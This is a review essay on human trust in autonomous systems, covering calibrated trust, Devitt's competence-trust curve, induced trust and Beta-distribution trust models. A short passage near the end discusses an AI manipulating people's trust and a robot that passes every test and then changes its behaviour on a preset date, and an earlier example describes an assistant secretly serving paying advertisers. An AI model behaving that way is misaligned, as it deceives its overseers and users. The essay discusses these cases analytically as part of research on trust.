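# Trust in autonomous systems: perceived competence and the risk of induced trust

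## Trust, reliance and what it takes to merit them

An autonomous system is a robot or program that selects and carries out actions without step-by-step human control. Examples include autopilots, driverless cars and AI assistants that book holidays for their users. People tend to trust such a system when it seems good at its job, and researchers study how that trust arises and whether it is warranted. Interest grew in the 1980s, as computers began to advise people on complex decisions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts early studies in which users followed a computer's advice even when it was clearly wrong. Other operators ignored control systems they should have heeded, which also led to accidents. Research on matching people's trust to a system's trustworthiness grew slowly alongside a larger effort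 to promote trust, and expanded rapidly only after about 2012.

A passenger's reliance on a driverless taxi is the act of getting in and letting it drive. Her trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable to the car because she expects it to serve her goals, chiefly arriving safely. The car's trustworthiness consists of the properties that would warrant her trust. Some of these belong to the car, such as how well it detects a cyclist at dusk, and some to the company behind it, such as whether it admits faults. Perceived trustworthiness is her own estimate of these properties, which may be badly wrong.

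How much people trust something often differs from how much they rely on it. A nervous passenger may take a taxi because the last bus has gone. In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke reported that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar degree on the advice of either. Because trust and reliance can differ, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to studies that equate trust with how often programmers accept AI-written code. A programmer short of time may accept code she does not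 trust.

### Three grounds of trust

The standard account of why one party trusts another comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor them. Vulnerability distinguishes trust from prediction. For example, employees can predict the reaction of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, but that doesn't make them willing to bring it.

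Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that the truster perceives in the other party: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust a brilliant analyst with the figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is a wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Most trusters would not see integrity in a person devoted to profit at all costs, because they would not accept that principle.

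Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. If the employee admits a mistake, an able and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use the admission to help the company at the employee's expense. A kind manager who lacks ability might do just as much damage by telling the wrong people. A serious lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can therefore undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues don't specify how low each can be before it does. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

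"Integrity" often has a wider sense that covers every aspect of trustworthiness related to motives, honesty and character. S. Kate Devitt's 2018 two-component model of trust in autonomous systems combines integrity in this wider sense with competence, the ability to do a given task well and reliably.

Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to a trustee that the truster perceives as acting with volition, which suits a coworker better than an autopilot. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, adapted the three grounds to machines. Ability corresponds to performance, which covers what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Integrity corresponds to process, which covers how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, which covers why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as they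 intended. This last correspondence is the weakest, because a machine can have a purpose that its operator understands without wishing the operator well.

Lee and See also describe trust as calibrated when it matches what the system merits for the task at hand. Overtrust exceeds what the system merits and leads to misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not. Trust that falls short leads to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. Their examples of misuse include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

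Trust can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. It has low resolution if it barely changes between a very reliable system and a poor one. It lacks specificity if it ignores differences between functions or moments, as when a passenger trusts the taxi equally on a dry road and in a snowstorm. People who are inclined to trust do not necessarily trust too much. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more study.

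### Competence and alignment

Lee and See's measure of calibration compares trust with capability, but a capable system can serve somebody other than its user. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues separate competence trust, the belief that an assistant has the skills to do what it is supposed to do, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant or its developers have the right motives and commitments towards the user. In their example, a user regards an assistant as a trusted friend and lets it book holidays to suit her tastes, but it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her. The booking may go smoothly, but she is mistaken about whose interests the assistant serves. This is hard for her to discover because the developer knows what the system optimises for and she does not.

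Alignment trust can be misplaced even when the developer has good intentions. For example, a company might train a medical assistant on posts from a forum where non-experts swap advice, and end up with a system that gives convincing but unsafe answers.

People seem to weigh both performance and morality, in proportions that vary with the system. Everett and colleagues describe research on 20 AI systems in which perceived performance was the stronger indicator of trust in Google Maps, and perceived morality the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. They also cite evidence that people place more trust in self-driving cars that protect them as passengers than in cars that protect pedestrians, which is a self-interested kind of alignment trust.

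### How people judge a system from cues

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) puts forward the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how people estimate trustworthiness from cues. A cue is any piece of evidence that seems to bear on trustworthiness, such as an accuracy figure, an error message, a company logo or a colleague's opinion.

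The model starts with the person's own standards, because a system's actual trustworthiness depends partly on them. Suppose a diagnostic aid is right 85% of the time. A novice who would do worse alone may reasonably find it trustworthy, while an expert might require 95%. Performance can also differ from one user to another. A program that classifies skin cancers with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets a 90% standard only for patients with light skin.

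An accurate estimate then depends on four conditions. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it varies with the quality in question, and it must be available. The person must also detect it and give it the right weight. For the taxi passenger, the car's crash rate is a relevant cue, but it does not help her if the company keeps it secret or publishes it behind a faint link that she never notices. Even if she reads it, she may give more weight to one smooth ride. Schlicker and colleagues cite several studies in which lay people gave more weight to a handful of their own experiences than to the results of large-scale testing.

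A cue can mislead whenever someone can produce it without the quality it seems to signal. Human-likeness is the clearest example, because a designer can give any system a name and a friendly voice, whatever its abilities, and people tend to trust it more as a result. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites evidence that sociable behaviour can make up for an AI system's low reliability in users' eyes. Cues from other people can also mislead, whether deliberately, as with Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data, or by accident, as with a colleague's ill-informed praise. An honest certificate can mislead too, if the certifier's standards differ from the reader's.

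Schlicker and colleagues present the model as a theory and leave the question of how people combine cues to experiments. It already helps separate two kinds of error. A passenger who ignores the crash rate has judged badly, but one who weighs every available cue sensibly and is wrong because the decisive cue was missing has judged well on poor evidence, so warning her about overtrust would not help.

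### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Some philosophers would reject much of this vocabulary. Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance, which can only be disappointed, and the debate still depends on that distinction. A collapsing shelf, for example, disappoints our reliance but does not betray us. Later accounts differ over what the truster must believe for betrayal to be possible. As Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) explain in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Karen Jones holds that the truster must believe the other acts from goodwill towards her. Katherine Hawley holds that the truster must believe the other has made a commitment and will keep it. Sceptics argue that AI systems have neither goodwill nor commitments, so it is a category error to speak of trusting them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European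 Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and criticised the group's guidelines as ethics washing, a display of ethics in place of the substance.

Defenders reply that people can trust a machine derivatively, through those who designed and tested it. That is plausible, but it concedes much to the sceptic, since the trust then rests on people. Manzini and colleagues add that mere reliance presupposes a law-like regularity which complex AI systems often lack, and that the resulting uncertainty is a mark of trust. But uncertainty alone seems too weak to indicate trust, since a farmer who counts on rain is also uncertain without trusting anyone.

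*Caveat usor* (2023), a philosophical paper on vigilance towards AI, takes a middle position that seems more promising. It grants that some forms of trust require motives or a moral standing that current AI systems lack. But another form is simply an unquestioning attitude, in which a person has stopped asking whether the system is doing its job. A passenger who has gone back to her phone trusts the taxi in this sense, even if it lacks motives and moral standing.

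The empirical questions remain whichever side is right. Everett and colleagues distinguish whether AI can take part in a relationship of trust from whether people treat it as if it could. The evidence suggests that people do. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". If the sceptics are wrong, it makes sense to ask how well that trust fits the system. If they are right, the passenger is in just as much danger, and because she has mistaken the kind of thing she is dealing with, there is even more reason to find out what led her to do so.

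### Manipulation and induced trust

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. A soothing voice that makes a passenger forget to ask about safety bypasses her reasoning, while a forged safety record exploits sound reasoning by giving it false premises. The distinction matters for consent as well as trust, because valid consent requires adequate understanding.

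Induced trust is trust that a system brings about by means that would work whether or not it merited the trust. No one has to intend this effect. The concept is close to one in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020), which defines trust as warranted if a change in the system's trustworthiness could, in principle, change how much people trust it. If people trust a self-driving taxi because of its published crash rate, their trust meets this condition as long as the figures are honest. Trust based on the taxi's voice does not, because the voice would sound the same in a worse car. Most real trust probably has both kinds of cause, so induced trust is a matter of degree.

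Whether a person trusts a system and whether the system merits it are separate facts, and they can combine in four ways.

| | The system merits trust | The system does not merit trust |
|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | A novice follows a diagnostic aid that is right 85% of the time, more often than the novice would be alone. | Pilots trust an autopilot and fail to take control as it crashes their Airbus A320. |
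| **The person withholds trust** | Paper-mill operators reject automated controllers that could have helped them. | An expert who does better unaided turns down the same diagnostic aid. |

The table shows whether trust was right, but not how it arose. Induced trust is most dangerous in the top right-hand cell, but it can fall in the top left by luck. Suppose a user trusts a holiday assistant only because of its warm manner, and the assistant happens to be competent and loyal to her interests. Her trust is well placed and she comes to no harm. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers would call this trust well-grounded but unjustified, because it reached the right level by chance. Conversely, someone who relies on a convincing but forged performance report has justified trust in a system that does not deserve it. The lucky user is still at risk. If the developer began selling her bookings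 to the highest bidder, the assistant's manner would stay as warm as before, and she would have no reason to trust it any less.

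## Devitt's model: trust that peaks at human-level competence

In a 2018 chapter, Devitt proposed that people's trust in a system rises with its competence until it is about as good as a person, then falls as it becomes too good for people to understand. Perfectly calibrated trust would keep rising with competence, provided the system also served people's interests. If Devitt is right, people will turn down some of the systems that could help them most.

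### Competence and integrity

Devitt writes the model as T = f(C, I), where T is trust, C is competence and I is integrity. Competence covers skills, reliability and experience, while integrity covers motives, honesty and character. Devitt took this division from management research, which suggests that people treat failures of competence and integrity differently. One lapse of integrity can destroy trust, whereas one incompetent act usually does not, and people generalise more widely from lapses of integrity. An accountant who lies about an invoice may lose her clients' trust in everything she does, while one who adds up a column wrongly may still seem a good judge of investments.

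People may forgive mistakes less readily in machines than in humans. Devitt's examples are an image classifier that mistook a pattern of wavy lines for a starfish, and the first fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot. Human drivers often crash because they misperceive something, but those crashes draw far less scrutiny than the Tesla crash did. Devitt argues that a single such error can end people's trust in a system with a good record, but does not measure this effect in the chapter.

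Integrity is harder to apply to machines, since few programs have anything like motives or character. Devitt suggests it may be enough for the engineers and companies behind a system to have integrity, as long as they report honestly to regulators on how it works.

A reviewer of the chapter objected to the place of reliability in the model, arguing that skills and experience make someone competent, while reliability is only a sign of competence. Devitt replied that reliability is a separate property of a trustworthy system and can vary while skills and experience stay the same. In Devitt's example, a skilled carpenter with years of experience starts drinking after a divorce and becomes unreliable. The example shows that skill and experience are not enough for reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability causes competence, because the drinking explains both the carpenter's unreliability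 and his poor work. If the reviewer is right, a researcher who scored skill and reliability separately might count the same quality twice. Devitt accepted that the model needed more work.

The chapter also doesn't specify the function f, which would determine how far competence can make up for missing integrity. Adding the two seems wrong. Devitt describes HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as fairly competent but without integrity, and greater competence would only make HAL more dangerous.

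### The curve

With integrity held constant, Devitt proposes that trust and competence have a roughly quadratic relation. The chapter draws this as a curve, gives no equation and says that the idea needs empirical testing. The following equation is an illustration and does not come from Devitt:

T = 1 − (c − 1)²

Here c is competence, on a scale where 0 is useless, 1 is the human level and 2 is twice as good as a human. Trust is 0.75 when c is 0.5, reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 1, then falls to 0.75 when c is 1.5 and to 0 when c is 2. The slope is 2(1 − c), which is positive below the human level and negative above it.

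The symmetry comes from the choice of equation, and we have no reason to expect it in real life. But in every version of the curve, trust falls at some point above human-level competence. An experiment needs at least three levels of competence to detect that shape, because two points can show a rise or a fall but not a peak.

Devitt is unclear about where trust peaks. The chapter first places the peak at human-level competence, but later describes trust as rising until competence "far exceeds human comprehension". These can be very different points. A pocket calculator is much better than any person at long division, yet few people find it unsettling. A brain surgeon performs at a human level by definition, but most patients could not follow what she does. Devitt suggests elsewhere that a patient might need to trust a surgeon at 0.99, on a scale from 0 to 1, before agreeing to an operation.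 Patients do agree, so people can evidently place great trust in competence they don't understand. Devitt also observes that people follow Google Maps without knowing how it works and don't seem bothered by this.

Devitt's partial answer is that where no individual can judge a complex system, people can rely on groups that have earned trust in the field, such as regulators, manufacturers and experienced operating staff. Patients rely on medical schools and licensing boards in much the same way. This suggests that trust should fall mainly when a system is hard to understand and nobody credible can vouch for it. This claim is more plausible than the claim that trust generally falls once competence exceeds the human level, but it is also narrower.

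### Move 37

Devitt's main example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On the 37th move of their second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where top players would not have expected it. According to Devitt, Lee was so shocked that he immediately left the table. The move proved very strong because it supported stones across a large area of the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

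Devitt argues that Lee could not trust the move when he saw it because he had no way to evaluate it. Go players form general beliefs about an opponent's style, which help them predict particular moves. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called beliefs of this kind overhypotheses. Against a human opponent, Lee could have drawn on what he knew of the player's teachers, past opponents and way of placing a stone, but he had little comparable knowledge of AlphaGo.

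The episode shows that even an expert may be unable to tell a superhuman choice from a blunder when he has to respond to it. It is weak evidence about trust, because Lee was AlphaGo's opponent and was not relying on the program, and nobody measured how much he trusted it. The value of the move also became clear later in the game. Go players have since learned from programs that they cannot beat. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments, the University of Cologne economist Irlenbusch (2026) cites research in which AI trainers improved the results of all the Go students and narrowed the gender gap between them.

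The stakes are higher when people must act before they can see how a decision turns out. Devitt imagines AlphaGo as a platoon commander that sends soldiers to a place that makes no sense to them and seems to put lives at needless risk, and concludes that they ought not to trust it, even if it has proved more competent than human commanders. Unlike the curve, which describes what people will do, this is a claim about what they should do. It seems too strong as a general rule. If the soldiers had good evidence about the commander's record and aims, refusing its orders could lead to deaths. But they would be right to hesitate if they could not tell a brilliant order from a malfunction.

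### Why trust might fall

Devitt attributes the fall in trust to people not understanding very capable systems. But people might distrust such systems for other reasons, and each reason leads to a different prediction.

| Cause of distrust | Where trust should be low | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| People do not understand the system. | Wherever its reasoning is too complex for the user, even if it performs below the human level | A good explanation |
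| People cannot check its results. | In tasks without a reliable test, at any level of competence | A means of verification, even without an explanation |
| It contradicts their own judgement. | Wherever disagreement is frequent, especially among confident users | Evidence of the user's own mistakes |
| It makes them feel inferior. | Above the individual user's own level, which may be far below that of the best humans | Avoiding the comparison, or presenting the system as a partner |

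None of these causes explains why trust would peak at human-level competence in particular. A chess beginner could feel inferior to a mediocre program, and a grandmaster could understand a very strong one.

Contradiction is a particularly poor explanation for a fall in trust, although Devitt cites work on people's aversion to systems that conflict with their forecasts. Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. If the system is also right 70% of the time, they will disagree on 42% of the questions. If it is always right, they will disagree only on the 30% she gets wrong. A more competent system would contradict her more often only if the weaker one tended to make the same mistakes she does, because the two would then agree even when both were wrong.

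### People who lose to a machine

The clearest evidence that superior performance can reduce trust comes from research on feelings of inferiority. Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People’s Willingness to Collaborate*, asked 797 participants to imagine having just finished a poker tournament. Each participant read about one opponent, either a person or an AI, who had done as well as the participant or better. They then rated how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task. On average, participants preferred the AI to the person, whichever result they read about. But those who imagined losing to the AI trusted it less, and were less willing to work with it, than those who imagined matching it.

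HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an account of the experiment from a Berlin research institute, attributes this to social comparison. People who feel outperformed may experience envy or self-doubt, and they protect their self-esteem by withdrawing from whoever outperformed them. Participants who lost to the AI rated its goodwill, integrity and even its competence lower.

That last result means the experiment doesn't fit Devitt's curve well. The curve describes people who trust a system less because they recognise that it is extremely able, but these participants seem to have thought the AI less able after it won. They may therefore have trusted it less partly for the ordinary reason that it seemed less competent. Poker may also have influenced the ratings of integrity, because good players bluff, and a participant might reasonably question the honesty of a skilled opponent.

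The participants were also only imagining a defeat, with nothing at stake. The AI had beaten one person, which doesn't mean it was better than every human player. The experiment supports the idea that an unflattering comparison lowers trust, but it had no condition in which the AI did worse than the participant, so it could not have revealed a peak in trust.

### Trust in news about AI

A larger survey experiment is sometimes relevant to this question, though it measured something different. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read about advances in AI or other advances in science. Each person read three short excerpts, on linguistics, medicine and dating, and rated their trust in each advance on a five-point scale. In medicine, for example, the AI group read about an algorithm that detects cervical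 cancer from images, and the other group about an experimental mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer.

Participants trusted the AI advances less in all three areas. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in linguistics and 1.22 in dating. A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary. By that measure, the gap in medicine is small and the one in dating is very large.

These gaps do not show that people distrust superior competence, because Nikolova and Angrisani did not vary the AI's competence. The topics also differed in more than whether they involved AI. In the dating condition, one group read about romantic relationships with chatbots such as Replika, and the other read about the role of oxytocin and dopamine in love. A person can believe a finding about brain chemistry and dislike the idea of a chatbot as a partner, and it is hard to treat these reactions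 as different levels of the same trust.

The experiment is more useful as a check on Devitt's explanation. Participants also rated how well they understood each advance, how much it could benefit humanity, and how afraid or excited it made them. Differences in understanding accounted for only about 7% of the trust gap in linguistics, 10% in dating and 1% in medicine. Fear accounted for more of the gap than understanding did in linguistics, as did excitement in medicine and perceived benefit in dating. This is modest evidence against incomprehension as the main cause of distrust. Participants were rating their understanding of a news excerpt, which is easier to understand than how the system reaches its decisions. And since Nikolova and Angrisani did not assign people to different levels of understanding or fear, these percentages could partly reflect other differences between participants.

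### When people prefer the more capable system

People often prefer a system that can do better than a human. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in a particular setting. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable people would perceive the AI to be in each setting and how much the task called for a personal approach.

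People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personal approach. In all other settings, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. Under a strict version of Devitt's curve, where trust peaks at human-level competence, people would prefer a competent human to a more competent machine in both cases.

This evidence doesn't rule out the looser version of Devitt's model. A system can be somewhat better than a human forecaster without being beyond comprehension, and the meta-analysis puts slightly superior and vastly superior systems in the same category. The preference for humans is also hard to interpret, because it combines settings in which the AI seemed less capable with settings in which it seemed more capable but people wanted a personal approach. A patient who thinks an AI diagnoses better than her doctor might still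 want to hear bad news from the doctor. Making the AI more accurate wouldn't change that preference, because it is about how she is treated.

The preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so some people who speak well of a capable system may not use it.

### Control and confidence

In a survey mainly of experiments from 2020 to 2026, Irlenbusch rejects both the view that people generally avoid algorithms and the view that they generally prefer them. Irlenbusch argues that researchers should treat trust in AI as calibrated reliance. On this view, refusing to use a superior system is a calibration failure if people had credible evidence of its performance, but it can be justified if they object for other reasons, such as a lack of accountability.

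The survey also identifies a cause of rejection that Devitt's curve leaves out, which is the desire for control. In an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused agents that were demonstrably better than they were, whether the agents were AI systems or people, apparently because they wanted to make the decision themselves. In related work, performance feedback increased reliance on AI but rarely removed this desire. A person who wants control has the same reason to refuse a mediocre system as a brilliant one, although she loses more by refusing the brilliant one. Her behaviour could therefore look like growing distrust of superior systems even when her trust has not changed.

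Overconfidence has a similar effect. Irlenbusch describes research by Dargnies and colleagues in which managers kept making hiring decisions themselves, even though an algorithm was more efficient, because they overestimated their ability to choose recruits. They delegated more after receiving feedback on their mistakes. In a study by Jung and Seiter, people under time pressure became less confident in their forecasts and relied more on an algorithm. Both results fit the idea that people reject a system's answers when they are confident in their own.

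The evidence on explanations is less favourable to Devitt. If people distrusted capable systems only because they did not understand them, explanations should help. But in a film review classification task, Schmidt and colleagues found that highlighting the keywords a system had used, or displaying its confidence, could reduce people's trust when its reasoning looked unintuitive. Explaining how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics also failed to make people more willing to accept it. A poor explanation may merely expose how strange a system is, which would leave room for Devitt's view but would also mean that developers cannot restore trust just by disclosing more. Outcome feedback often improves people's reliance more than explanation does.

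People can even reason better alongside a machine when they know it is superior. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Bayer and Renou in which participants did better with human partners on simple reasoning tasks, but better with AI or expert human partners on difficult ones. On the difficult tasks, knowing that the partner reasoned correctly helped participants, regardless of whether the partner was human.

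A direct test of Devitt's curve would hold the task and the system's apparent integrity constant while raising its competence from below the human level to far above it. Irlenbusch's survey reports no such experiment. It does include an inverted U, from research by Luo and colleagues on AI coaching for sales staff, but that curve compares workers of different ranks, not AIs of different competence. Middle-ranked workers gained most from the coaching, while the lowest-ranked suffered from information overload and the highest-ranked were more averse to the AI. In another experiment, by Diecidue and colleagues, people failed to respond adequately to changes in how likely a machine's predictions were to be accurate. If that is common, a graph of trust against competence might be closer to a flat line than to a hump.

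### A proof that experts could check

Trust matters less when people can check what a system has done. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a commentary on Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment, gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with machine learning. The researchers had never imagined what the AI found and could not explain it, but they did not need to follow its reasoning because they could observe that halicin killed resistant bacteria.

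Mathematics allows an even stricter check. In November 2026, a committee of five outside experts accepted an AI proof from OpenAI that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. Physicists had used the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, for decades without such a proof. OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof accepted by Lean's central checker, its kernel, is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody needs to read the proof.

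The experts still had to read the theorem's statement, because a flawless proof is of little use if it proves something other than the announced result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on 3 November that the committee was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explained that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

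The computer established that the proof was valid, which left the experts with a much smaller task that they could do themselves. A physicist's intuition that the proof looked right would not have shown that every step was valid, and trusting OpenAI's model would not have revealed that the theorem was too weak. The experts were still planning meetings to help the wider community understand the results.

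The case is evidence against the idea that people will reject whatever they don't understand. It is weaker evidence against a fall in trust, because the committee could accept the proof without trusting the system that produced it. Success with one proof also did not lead the experts to accept the next. When they released OpenAI's remaining material, they marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about. The soldiers in Devitt's platoon would find it harder to be this careful, because no computer can certify an order and they might discover a mistake only after obeying the order.

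### Trust that a system manufactures

Distrust of superior systems would at least keep people on their guard. Devitt found it more frightening that a future autonomous system might be clever enough to "manipulate consent and trust" and so make people trust it. Devitt credited this idea to a talk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave at New York University in October 2016. Such a system could exploit people's biases, or their habit of expecting the future to resemble the past. Devitt's example is a robot that passes every test and then changes its behaviour on a date its programmers have set.

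This fear undermines an assumption behind the curve, which Devitt draws with integrity held constant as competence rises. People have to judge integrity from cues, and seeming honest is a skill. If a system becomes more persuasive as it becomes more capable, its perceived integrity will rise with its competence. Trust could then keep rising far past human-level competence, whether or not the system deserved it. Evidence that people reject superior systems gives little reassurance, because the AI opponent in the poker vignette, for example, didn't try to persuade anyone to trust it.

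A system can influence trust in this way without a hidden aim or even much intelligence. Devitt quotes Tom Gruber, who worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri, as saying that a better voice "pulls the user in". Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Xu and colleagues on a large truck-sharing platform, where a voice chatbot called drivers about orders. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of a call that it was an AI, the drivers' response rate fell by 11%. Vocal fillers, the small hesitations of ordinary speech, reduced this effect by making the chatbot seem more socially present, although they gave drivers no information about whether an order was worth taking.

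## Trust as a running record of successes and failures

Devitt's curve relates trust to a fixed level of competence, but people usually learn how competent a system is by using it. Several researchers have therefore modelled trust as a running record that improves when the system succeeds and worsens when it fails. The most explicit of these models, in Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), reduces the record to two numbers, one for successes and one for failures. In this model, trust keeps rising with reliability and does not peak at the human level.

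If people formed trust this way, a system could keep their trust only by performing well in front of them. A friendly voice or a reassuring label would help at first, then matter less with every task. In experiments, people learn from a machine's performance, but they sometimes follow a machine they have just watched fail.

### Two earlier models

In 1992, Lee and Moray asked participants to run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it on a ten-point scale. As Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) explain in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, a pump failed during one trial on one day and during every trial on another. Lee and Moray fitted the ratings with a time-series equation, in which each value depends partly on earlier ones. In words, it is:

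Trust now = a fraction of previous trust + effects of current and previous performance + effects of current and previous faults + random variation

Trust therefore has inertia, and a fault can still affect it on the next trial, when the pump is working again. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have influenced the result by telling participants to assess the plant's performance, which may have encouraged them to ignore everything else.

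OPTIMo, a model that Xu and Dudek published in 2015, treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from its causes and effects. According to Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, the causes are the person's previous trust and the machine's recent performance, and the effects are how often the person takes control and any trust ratings they give. An operator who keeps taking control probably has little trust in the machine, even if she says otherwise. Xu and Dudek fitted a separate model to each user.

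### The Beta model

Guo and Yang describe trust as a number from 0, for no trust, to 1, for complete trust. They assume that a person's trust at any moment follows a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape, and the model's prediction is its mean:

Trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting values of a and b represent the person's attitude before using the system. Both the starting values and the amounts added can differ from person to person.

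For example, suppose a success adds 10 and a failure adds 20. These weights come from *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021), which uses the model to plan a robot's actions. The update rule printed in that paper swaps the success and failure cases, but the rest of the paper uses a for successes, as here.

| Record so far | Trust | After one success | After one failure |
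|---|---|---|---|
| a = 100, b = 50 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| a = 1,000, b = 500 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| a = 50, b = 100 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Guo and Yang designed the model to have three properties of human trust observed in earlier experiments. The first is continuity. Trust after a task depends on trust before it, because each result adds to the existing record.

The second is negativity bias, meaning failures usually affect trust more than successes do. In the first row, a failure lowers trust by 0.078, while a success raises it by 0.021. The failure has twice the weight of a success but almost four times the effect, because trust of 0.67 has further to fall than to rise. After that failure, the system needs four successes in a row to get back to 0.67.

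The bias can disappear when trust is low. In the bottom row, a success raises trust by 0.042 and a failure lowers it by 0.039. With these weights and a record of this size, successes have the larger effect whenever trust is below about 0.35, because a person who already expects failure learns little from another one.

The third property is stabilisation. The person in the middle row has ten times as much experience as the person in the top row, and one more failure barely changes her trust, which already reflects the failures she has seen.

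### Why trust settles below reliability

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time. In ten typical tasks, nine successes add 90 to a and one failure adds 20 to b. Over a long period these additions swamp the starting values, so trust approaches 90/110, or 0.82. If r is reliability, and s and f are the weights of a success and a failure, the general formula is:

Long-run trust = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

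Trust settles below 0.9 only because a failure counts twice as much as a success. It would settle at exactly 0.9 if the weights were equal. With a weight of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, a system would have to be right about 95% of the time for trust to reach 0.9.

This gap does not prove that the person trusts the system too little. A trust rating of 0.82 is not an estimate that the system is right 82% of the time, so the two numbers need not match. Giving failures extra weight can also be sensible. If a drone overlooks an armed attacker, the harm may far outweigh the benefit of one correct all-clear.

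The starting values do not appear in the long-run formula, so first impressions eventually stop mattering. For example, two people might use the same 90% reliable system. One likes its manner and starts with trust of 0.67 (a = 100, b = 50), while the other dislikes it and starts at 0.33 (a = 50, b = 100). After 100 typical tasks, their trust is 0.80 and 0.76, but after only ten it is 0.73 and 0.54. A likeable manner could therefore matter a great deal for a system that people use only a few times.

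Stabilisation also has a drawback. Suppose the first of these people uses the system for 1,000 tasks and it then breaks down completely. According to the model, her trust would not drop below 0.5 until the 353rd failure in a row. A real person would surely notice sooner. The model gives this result because it assumes that the system's ability never changes, so a run of failures can only be bad luck. Guo and Yang acknowledge this limitation.

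### How well the model fits

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment with simulated drones. Participants used a joystick to control four drones while also checking the drones' images for threats. They could see only one of the two displays at a time, which gave them a reason to rely on automatic threat alerts. The alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

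The test used the ratings of 39 participants. To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38, then adjusted them to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for OPTIMo. For most participants, failures had more weight than successes.

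Guo and Yang's comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. They wanted all three models to use the same information, so they removed the evidence about when people step in, which is one of OPTIMo's main strengths. They also did not compare their model with a simple guess that trust stays where the person last reported it. That guess might have done well too, because most participants' trust levelled off during the experiment. More frequent reports reduced the error, from 0.085 when participants reported their trust every 25th trial to 0.059 when they reported it every second trial.

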